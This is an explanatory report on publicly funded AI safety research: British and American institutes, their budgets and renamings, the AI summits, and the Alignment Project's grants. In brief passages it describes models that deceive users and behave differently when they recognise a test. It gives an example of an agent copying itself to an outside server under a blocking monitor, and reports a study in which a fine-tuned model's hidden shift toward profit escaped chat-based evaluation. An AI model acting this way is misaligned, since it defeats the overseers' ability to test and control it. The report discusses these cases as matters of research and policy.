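# Government-funded AI safety research and the international summits it informs

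## What is government-funded AI safety research, and why is it tied to summits?

Government-funded AI safety research is the publicly funded study of how artificial intelligence (AI) can cause serious harm and how to measure, prevent or limit that harm. Some of it is done by national institutes, government bodies that test the most capable AI models or fund work on their risks. Universities, charities and companies do the rest with public grants. Britain launched the first national institute in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where it was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. The United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India followed within about two years, according to the human-rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

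The names have since changed, which makes older documents confusing. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the acronym AISI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

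### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose system can do many tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or making images, as Australia's Department of Industry explains in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example. A government spokesperson told LBC that AISI tested it shortly before its public release in September 2026 (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). The term excludes chess engines, because they do only one task, and general-purpose models that were the best in the world three years ago, because newer models have overtaken them.

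AI safety research covers the harms of AI systems and ways to remedy them. In February 2025, for instance, AISI set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI, including to make images of child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the team in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

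An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Evaluators can test capability by asking a model to break into a practice computer network, tendency by watching whether it deceives its user when nobody has told it to, and safeguards by trying to talk it past them. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Rachovitsa lists chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with manipulation, among the subjects it covers.

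Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI leads with Canadian, corporate and charitable partners, pays for this research, including techniques to keep systems responsive to human oversight. DSIT's July 2025 announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the goal both as AI that behaves as designed and as AI that always acts in our interests. These goals differ, because a system can do exactly what its designer wanted and still harm everyone else.

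Systemic safety research studies how to protect institutions, infrastructure and society from the effects of AI in use, rather than how to make the model itself safer. In October 2026 the British government promised money for tools that find weak points in critical infrastructure before attackers do, and for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Much of this work is closer to civil defence than to laboratory science, though there is no sharp line between the two.

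### Four kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any agreed limit or duty on developing or using AI. It can be a voluntary commitment, a technical standard, a law or a treaty. These differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

A voluntary commitment is morally but not legally binding on whoever signs it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, they agreed to take advice from governments when deciding at what point a risk becomes unmanageable. A company that ignores such a promise faces bad press and perhaps pressure from ministers. The wording is often loose as well. In the pledges that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the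 White House?* (2025), the companies undertake to "work toward information sharing", a phrase that sets no deadline. States also make voluntary commitments. The declaration that governments endorsed at Bletchley, which Rachovitsa describes as a political commitment, creates no legal duty.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, such as test a model or report an incident. It becomes binding only when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law, and that contract or law sets any penalty for not meeting it. The White House pledges cite the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of what companies might adopt.

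A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, willing or not, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass, covers cyber security in general but illustrates this. According to 10 Downing Street's press release of 1 December 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, providers of essential services would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, and the negligent would face tougher fines.

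A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and normally binds companies only through national law. A state that breaches a treaty is accountable to the other parties, but often risks little more than its reputation. According to Rachovitsa, the first treaty on AI is a convention on AI and human rights that states negotiated through the Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation.

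In the same release, Downing Street calls for agreement on "four key guardrails" as the content of the Manchester Compact, the agreement on human control of AI that Britain has proposed to the G20. The term "guardrails" is confusing here because the four are aims (control, openness about risks, independent checking and public benefit), and each could take the form of a pledge, a standard, a law or a treaty.

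### The summits

The relevant summits are the AI summits and the G20. The AI summits began at Bletchley and have a new host each time. Rachovitsa credits their flexibility and informality with keeping governments interested. The older and broader G20 brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Together, its members produce 85% of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The G20 presidency changes hands every year.

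The host of each AI summit picks its theme, and the themes have widened beyond safety. Bletchley had safety in its title, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris chose the word "action". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from the think tank BISI, describes New Delhi as the Global South's first chance to lead on AI governance. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a Sanskrit motto about welfare for all, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The Swiss government's priorities for Geneva are prosperity and trustworthy use, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Researchers who study loss of control over AI therefore compete for attention with people who come to discuss farming, medicine and investment.

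The G20 first took up AI as an economic issue. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists new technologies third, after lighter regulation and energy. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* (November 2025) also puts growth, trade and investment first in its plans for Britain's year. A year later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AI to the top. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates for the Miami summit.

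| Date | Summit | Host | Stated theme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Safety risks of advanced AI and a shared scientific understanding of them | Rachovitsa |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | UK government |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France | Action on AI, as in the title | DSIT |
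| 16–20 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness for all" | BISI; Outlook India |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | United States | Lighter regulation, energy supply chains, new technologies | WLRN; US Department of State |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | BAKOM |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | United Kingdom | Global economic stability at first; AI at the top of the agenda since November 2026 | Cabinet Office; 10 Downing Street |

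The gaps between the AI summits have grown steadily, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028.

### Why governments pay for it

AI companies are rich and employ many of the best people in the field, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should fund AI safety research.

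Part of the answer is that the companies hold most of the knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert synthesis of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, links this concentration to gaps in what policymakers know and notes that companies often treat their data and methods as commercial secrets. University researchers don't have much better access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes published model summaries with little detail, restricted access to the models, and academic partnerships in which the company must approve what its partners publish. These limits make it hard for outsiders to verify safety claims.

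A government institute can offer a developer more than a professor can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions intelligence about threats, money for security, and a channel through which rival firms can share information. But the institute's access to models still depends largely on the developer's goodwill. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute continued to work closely with the company.

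Another problem is that safety research also benefits developers who don't pay for it. Suppose a method for catching sabotage by an AI system costs £10 million to develop and is worth £4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain £20 million, but no single developer will fund the work, because it would spend £10 million to gain £4 million while its rivals got the method free. These figures are invented, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably supplies too little safety research because the research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. The case is weaker for research that improves one firm's own product, since customers will pay for that. The paper leaves open how much of the research society needs is exploratory.

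*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) extends the reasoning to the tests themselves, arguing that governments should fund them like any other system of scientific measurement and protect them by law from the firms being tested. Some problems are also too big for small grants. *Expert Survey* (2025) counted a research area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It singled out supply-chain security as an important area that didn't meet this standard and so needed the larger, longer funding that governments usually provide.

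Some people doubt that governments should do this work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that the US Congress might underfund even a well-designed public body, and that firms will share less with an agency that could use the information against them. It prefers a neutral private body and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already runs an information-sharing agreement. The worry about funding looks justified in the United States, where AP puts CAISI's funding at about an eighth of AISI's, but unjustified so far in Britain. The worry that firms will withhold information is harder to dismiss, but ministers most need evidence from people the industry does not employ, which an industry-run forum cannot supply.

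Ministers need government-funded safety research because they have to defend their choices in public, whether they restrict an industry or leave it alone. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace human control. He based this on a letter from AISI, and read out both the institute's warning and its admission that it remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The same warning from a developer would have sounded to MPs like marketing or lobbying.

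Research that is independent of companies can still depend on ministers, however. When DSIT renamed the institute in 2025, it ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, although the responsible minister insisted that the institute's work would not change. Rachovitsa sees a political retreat from safety to security alone. That seems too strong, because AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after the change of name, and its letter of November 2026 is about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. But Rachovitsa is right that a government that pays for research can also narrow it.

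Foreign governments have their own reasons to distrust one country's institute, and the International AI Safety Report is meant to address this. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while the experts kept full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the British government commissioned the report and its secretariat is inside AISI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

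### What a summit date does to the research

People in one country can use, or be harmed by, a model that a company built in another. Evidence about AI safety is therefore most useful when many governments are about to discuss it, so governments time the publication of institutes' findings for summits.

The summits affect when this work is published. The first full International AI Safety Report came out at the end of January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second appeared on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the New Delhi summit opened. On 1 December 2026, less than two weeks before the Miami summit, 10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the summit began. Technical standards take longer than that to write, so either the drafting was already well advanced or the document will be an outline.

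Governments also use summits to announce funding. AISI named the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project on 19 February 2026, while leaders were meeting in New Delhi. But funding is less closely tied to summits than reports are, because the money depends on the finance ministry, even if a summit can determine when it is announced. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025, when no summit was near, and AISI's largest recent funding increase came in the run-up to the British budget of October 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI models.

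A report with a fixed publication date can miss important developments, because it must stop taking in evidence some time before it appears and is not replaced until the next one. In a letter of November 2026, AISI judged that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", a change that a report published in February could not have included. Burnham conceded that his own timetable had a similar problem when he told MPs that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

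### From money to rule

For public research to end in a limit that a developer must obey, five things have to happen in turn:

1. A government provides money.
2. Researchers use it to produce a finding.
3. Several states accept the finding.
4. Those states agree on a text.
5. Legislatures or regulators turn the text into a rule that someone can enforce.

Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded. Funded research can produce no usable finding because a developer withholds its model, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an ability that BISI highlights from the 2026 report. Other countries may not accept a sound finding. Rachovitsa describes a US government that now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" and regards many of the others as hypothetical. States that accept the same evidence can still refuse a common text, since a government may object to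 foreign limits on its companies whatever the evidence shows. According to AP, President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a view that does not depend on test results. Finally, leaders can sign a text that contains no legally enforceable commitments.

Governments can also skip steps. A parliament can pass an AI law that isn't based on any internationally accepted finding, and leaders can sign a declaration for diplomatic reasons that researchers had no part in.

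## How much public money is spent, and by whom?

Until October 2026, Britain planned to spend £60 million a year on AISI, while Congress gave its American counterpart, CAISI, $10 million. Neither sum is large for a government. DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £240 million for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, about 0.4% of a research budget of £58.5 billion. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets six times as much over the same period. Britain also spends more on other kinds of measurement, with £558 million going to the National Measurement System, which maintains standards for quantities such as mass and time.

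DSIT was planning to cut AISI's budget by 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year. The budget would then have stayed flat until 2029/30, so inflation would have reduced its value every year. DSIT's stated aim was to "maintain current operations", although AISI has to test models that become more capable every few months.

### The institutes side by side

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, September 2026) lists comparable institutes in Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. China is not on the list. Several Chinese bodies share the work, so it is hard even to define a budget for it.

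| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Latest yearly budget | Period | Staff | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AISI | November 2023 | DSIT (in 2025) | £60m, plus a share of the £120m announced in October 2026 | 2026/27 to 2029/30; none stated for the £120m | More than three times CAISSI's | None |
| United States: CAISSI | By fiscal 2024 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m, plus $5m from a loan | Fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's | None |
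| Germany: DE-AISI | Decided in June 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Unsettled in September 2026 |
| European Union: AI Office | Not checked | European Commission | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | By about the end of 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
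| Australia | By September 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China: several bodies | No single institute | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Where a cell reads "not checked", the government may well have published the figure. The staff comparison comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. The article gives the ratio of staff between the two institutes but no headcount for either.

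Neither AISI nor CAISSI can order a developer to do anything. As Wählisch points out, AISI can find a dangerous capability but cannot make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for another test. If AISI harshly criticizes a developer in public, it could also lose the goodwill on which its access to models depends. Companies can mention in their own reports that a government tested a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

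A government can have powers that its institute lacks. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce, CAISSI's parent department, used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. AISI has no more legal power than CAISSI but appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber attacks. This influence doesn't appear in a budget, and a new prime minister could end much of it by choosing a different adviser.

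### Is the American budget $10 million or $15 million?

Published figures for the American centre's funding differ. The Associated Press (2026) reports an allocation of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer reports about $15 million this year, and almost six times as much for AISI.

The $10 million and $15 million figures are both right, but they count different things. The centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer gets $15 million by adding one year's half of the loan to the regular budget. That is the better measure of what the centre can spend this year, but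 $10 million is the better measure of what the United States has committed, because a borrower normally has to repay a loan.

The two comparisons with Britain also seem to use different years. At the rate of $1 to £0.7472 that the broadcaster CNA used in October 2026, AISI's planned £60 million is about $80 million, which matches the eightfold gap that the Associated Press reports. The £66 million that AISI had in 2025/26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times Transformer's $15 million. Neither ratio seems to include the British increase of October 2026.

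Congress may narrow the gap a little. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum as an amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need, according to FedScoop. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stopped the committee from going above $20 million. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

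### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, a few days before his Budget, British finance minister John Healey announced the spending in the table below. The sums come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Item | Sum | Period stated |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab | £165m | None |
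| AISI (additional) | £120m | None |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | None |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | None |
| Sovereign AI Fund (additional) | £60m | None |
| Research and procurement scheme (additional) | £60m | None |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | None |
| AI Economics Institute (additional) | £23m | Three years |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | None |
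| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | None |
| Total | £621m | |

The Treasury also promised a centre in Manchester to train government cyber experts, but gave no cost for it. It promised another £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, though this may overlap with the money for the AI Economics Institute.

*Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, puts the package higher, at more than £700 million, mainly because it adds a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and counts £80 million for procurement instead of £60 million. Healey also announced £40 million in the Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

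Two-thirds of the £621 million comes under the Treasury's heading "AI Security", but much of that is not AI safety research. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre use AI to defend computer networks against any attacker. The AI Biosecurity Lab is a borderline case. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will begin with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Both would be useful even if AI posed no danger, but they would also limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen. Only the £120 million for AISI, 19% of the total, goes to a body whose main job is to study and test frontier AI. Adding the lab brings the share to 35%.

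The lack of stated funding periods matters most for AISI. If it receives the £120 million evenly over the four years of DSIT's plan, its budget will rise by half, to £90 million a year. If the extra money starts in April 2027 and lasts three years, AISI will have £100 million a year. If the money has to last ten years, the increase will be only £12 million a year, twice the amount that DSIT had just cut. The word "additional" indicates that the money comes on top of the £240 million, and techUK, which had lobbied for more AISI funding, counts the AI security money as new. The four-year reading is plausible because it matches the government's existing plans, but the Treasury's announcement does not confirm it.

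### How to compare the sums fairly

Governments announce multi-year totals, sometimes more than once, and often include company contributions. This makes it hard to tell from the headlines how much Britain spends each year on AISI and the AI Biosecurity Lab together.

1. Add up the announcements. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI in June 2025, and DSIT listed £240 million in October 2025. In October 2026 came £120 million more for AISI and what the LBC journalist Jacob Paul, in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, called a £300 million laboratory. The total is £900 million.
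2. Remove money that the government has announced twice. The £240 million of October 2025 is the £240 million of June, so £660 million remains.
3. Remove gifts in kind. Up to £200 million of the laboratory's £300 million consists of credits, access to models and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic. That leaves £460 million of public money.
4. Divide by the number of years. Over the four years to 2029/30, £460 million is £115 million a year.
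5. Convert to one currency. At CNA's exchange rate, £115 million is about $154 million.

The headline total was almost twice the amount of public money. Healey announced the £120 million again in the Budget, so counting it twice would overstate public spending even more.

Step 3 is reasonable because a company that gives away £100 million in model credits sets the price of those credits itself, and providing them may cost it much less. The laboratory also can't use credits to pay a biologist or rent a building. The gifts may still be very useful to the laboratory, but they are best listed separately, at the donor's valuation and under the donor's name.

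Step 4 is the weakest, because it assumes that all the October 2026 funding runs from the current financial year to 2029/30. If it starts in April 2027 instead, the two bodies get about £133 million ($178 million) a year between them.

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA, which does not give a source for the figure. On that basis, $154 million is about 1.3% of Anthropic's yearly spending. AISI's £90 million ($120 million) a year is about 1%, and the American centre's $15 million is about 0.1%.

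The figure for Anthropic's expenses covers everything the company does and doesn't separate out its safety work, so this comparison can't show whether governments or companies spend more on safety research. Government testers also don't need a developer's budget, just as a car-safety laboratory doesn't need a car maker's. The gap matters most in hiring, because government testers and developers want the same few hundred or few thousand specialists and, as Kratsios told Congress, developers can pay them more. It also matters for research that goes beyond testing finished models, because researchers may need computing power to train their own.

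Budgets are also hard to compare between governments. An institute inside a large ministry may get its offices, lawyers and security checks from other budgets, while an independent body has to pay for them itself. DSIT also warns that its planned spending figures are a guide and may not match what it actually spends. With the October increase, AISI's yearly budget is probably about twelve times CAISSI's regular $10 million, or eight times the $15 million that includes the loan. Adjusting for most of these differences would not close the gap.

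### New names and new missions

Money is only one way a government steers an institute. The American centre received $10 million in both fiscal 2024, under President Biden, and fiscal 2026, under President Trump. In between, the Trump administration gave it a new name and mission.

Britain was the first to change. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that AISI would replace "safety" with "security" in its name. He wanted the institute to concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech, and to work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists. In the same announcement, DSIT presented a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. This made Anthropic a government partner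 in economic policy while AISI was testing the company's models.

The Department of Commerce followed in June 2025 by dropping "safety" from the name of its own institute. According to Wählisch, the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. The centre's name changed again between July and November 2026 to include "Super Intelligence".

The American government seems to be using "superintelligence" more loosely than its usual meaning of AI that far exceeds human abilities. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on 30 September 2026, describes the agency's research, testing and standards work. Its illustration still shows icons for areas of AI such as health, energy and cars, which suggests that NIST simply retitled its old page on AI. If so, the centre's new name alone does not show that it has begun to study machines cleverer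 than people.

Critics took the changes of 2025 as a sign that both governments were dropping safety. Rachovitsa sees a retreat to security alone in Britain. Wählisch objects to how easily a new administration can redirect an institute's research, its relations with companies and its choice of which risks deserve attention. Kyle had already promised, when he announced AISI's new name, that its work "won't change", and had presented the new focus as protection from people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and way of life. In Washington, Kratsios in effect defended the centre when he told Congress in July 2026 that testing and evaluation were important work and asked for resources to do it.

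Kyle's promise that the institute's work would not change was mostly right about frontier AI but wrong about bias, because he also told the institute to stop focusing on it. There is a reasonable case for that decision, because other public bodies can study discrimination by a hiring system, while few can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Germany is now having the same argument before its institute exists. Wählisch reports that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants the institute to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, whereas researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

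In the United States, the work seems to have survived the first change of name. According to Transformer's sources, the centre went on testing frontier models as it had under Biden, and its head of AI safety is still Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. The events of 2026 are more worrying than either new name. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. In May the Department of Commerce took down, without explanation, a web page section about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. An institute that keeps its budget, staff and technical skill can still be of little use to other governments if they never see its results.

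Wählisch accepts that politics will always influence a public institute, and thinks it should, because deciding which risks a society will accept is political. To protect the science, he recommends stable funding, openness about research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. AISI has had a published budget plan to 2029/30, which gives it more stability than CAISSI gets from yearly appropriations. The House bill would give the American centre a legal basis that a hostile administration could not easily remove. But to prevent a repeat of April and June 2026, a law would also have to limit the White House's power to dismiss the centre's head and withhold its reports.

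## What do the research grants pay for?

AISI's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which averages about £450,000 per project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows grants to cover salaries, materials, software licences, computing, travel and a share of office rent, but not lobbying.

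### From a research question to a grant

The scheme started from two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas*, and it funds work on both. The first is how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and the second is how to design a system that doesn't try. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might copy itself to an outside server. Researchers who build a monitor to block the copying are working on the first question, which is called control. Those who train the agent never to attempt it are working on the second, which is called alignment in the narrow sense.

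AISI had £15 million for the grants. It opened the call for applications on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers of any nationality could apply through a university, non-profit organisation or company, and AISI offered to help people without an employer find a host. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words on the first form for the problem, 500 for the planned results and 200 for the budget.

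AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's "research sponsors", the experts who later follow the projects, judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and it had to pass on all five. The published timetable gave the sponsors one week, and 101 proposals made the shortlist.

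Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its proposal with a sponsor's help. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel that assessed the final versions so that they couldn't favour their own teams. A selection board awarded grants to 60 projects, six in ten of those shortlisted. The sponsors had already rejected all but about one in eight applicants, based on a short form, before the independent panel saw any proposals.

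Grant winners receive their money monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This is hard on small charities without savings. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one payment in advance. Teams typically have a monthly call with their sponsor and can ask for cloud computing. Instead of a grant, companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

The projects are also short. AISI recommended four to six months for those it funds directly and six to 24 months for the rest. At a webinar in August 2025, somebody objected that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetables.

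Researchers own any intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and pass it on to others. Researchers must also send AISI a final report. AISI doesn't guarantee that results will be published, because publication rules depend on the project and its funders. Projects with venture capital, for example, may involve commercial secrets.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer. By August, AISI had announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The extra £120 million that AISI was promised in October could pay for a new round, but The Straits Times, reporting the increase, mentioned only AISI's testing of models. AISI told unsuccessful applicants in 2025 that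 they could revise their proposals for a later round, but none has opened yet.

### What the projects are trying to find out

At least one project has already published a substantial but discouraging result. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a method meant to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. The Alignment Project and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving funded the work. Developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, but they can't supply an example for every situation. In alignment midtraining, they train the model between these two steps on many documents about the rules or values it should follow.

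The team invented a game in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew or the one that complies with a charter of seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available model, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the model couldn't tell from the examples which motive was right. When the researchers later tested it on choices where the cheapest crew broke the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%.

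The altered model still gave correct answers about the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so an evaluator who only chatted with it would not have noticed the difference.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the seven rules. Midtraining raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, which is still too low for a safety rule. A smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, improved only from 26% to 37%.

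The ships and the charter are fictional, and the fine-tuning was much lighter than a commercial developer's. Baines and colleagues also accept that frontier companies probably do midtraining differently. The study therefore doesn't show that the method fails in commercial models. But given its results, a developer who relies on midtraining should publish evidence that it works, because little is public now.

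AISI has described three other projects in some detail. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden goal. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it tell fact from opinion.

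The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules and incentives so that people who follow their own interests still produce the result you want. A designer can make an AI system forget something, an option economists don't normally have, and Bergemann and Morris want to know when that helps people control the system. With Andrew Koh, they have since written *Mechanism design for alignment and control* (2026), which has almost the same title as their grant.

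At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Training can reach many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, reaches solutions according to a known probability distribution. They will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions. This is the most speculative of the three projects, because predictable training only helps if researchers can also tell which solutions are aligned.

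### Which risks get the money

Britain has three other relevant programmes. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* explains that the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which the government announced at the Seoul summit, pay for research on protecting society from AI failures. AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 for work on misuse, cyber attacks and safeguards. Safeguarded AI belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government agency that funds high-risk research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives the programme's budget.

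| Programme | Main subject | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Making AI systems behave as intended, and containing them if they don't | Over £27m; usually £50,000 to £1m per project | AISI |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AI in workplaces, hospitals, courts, infrastructure and public debate | Up to £200,000 each for 20 projects | AISI |
| Challenge Fund | Misuse, cyber attacks and ways around safeguards | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | AISI |
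| Safeguarded AI | Mathematically rigorous assurance about AI systems | £59m | Transformer; DSIT |

The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI together have about £86 million. The 20 systemic grants cost at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million the government offered at Seoul. So research on making AI systems safe gets more than 20 times as much as research on how hospitals, employers and courts can cope with them. Britain also plans to spend much more than this on defence against biological and cyber attacks, but that money goes mainly to the government's own laboratory and tools.

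The imbalance may be justified, because losing control of a very capable system might be irreversible and experiments on large models need expensive computing. A study of how local councils use AI may need little more than a few salaries. But councils, hospitals and employers are using AI now, and £200,000 won't pay a team for long. AISI called the systemic awards "seed grants", which implies it expected the best projects to need more money.

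AISI's own staff had less control over the early stages of selection for the systemic grants. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the evaluation. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel led by Siân John of the security company NCC Group assessed those. But AISI made the final choice, so it has a decisive say in both schemes.

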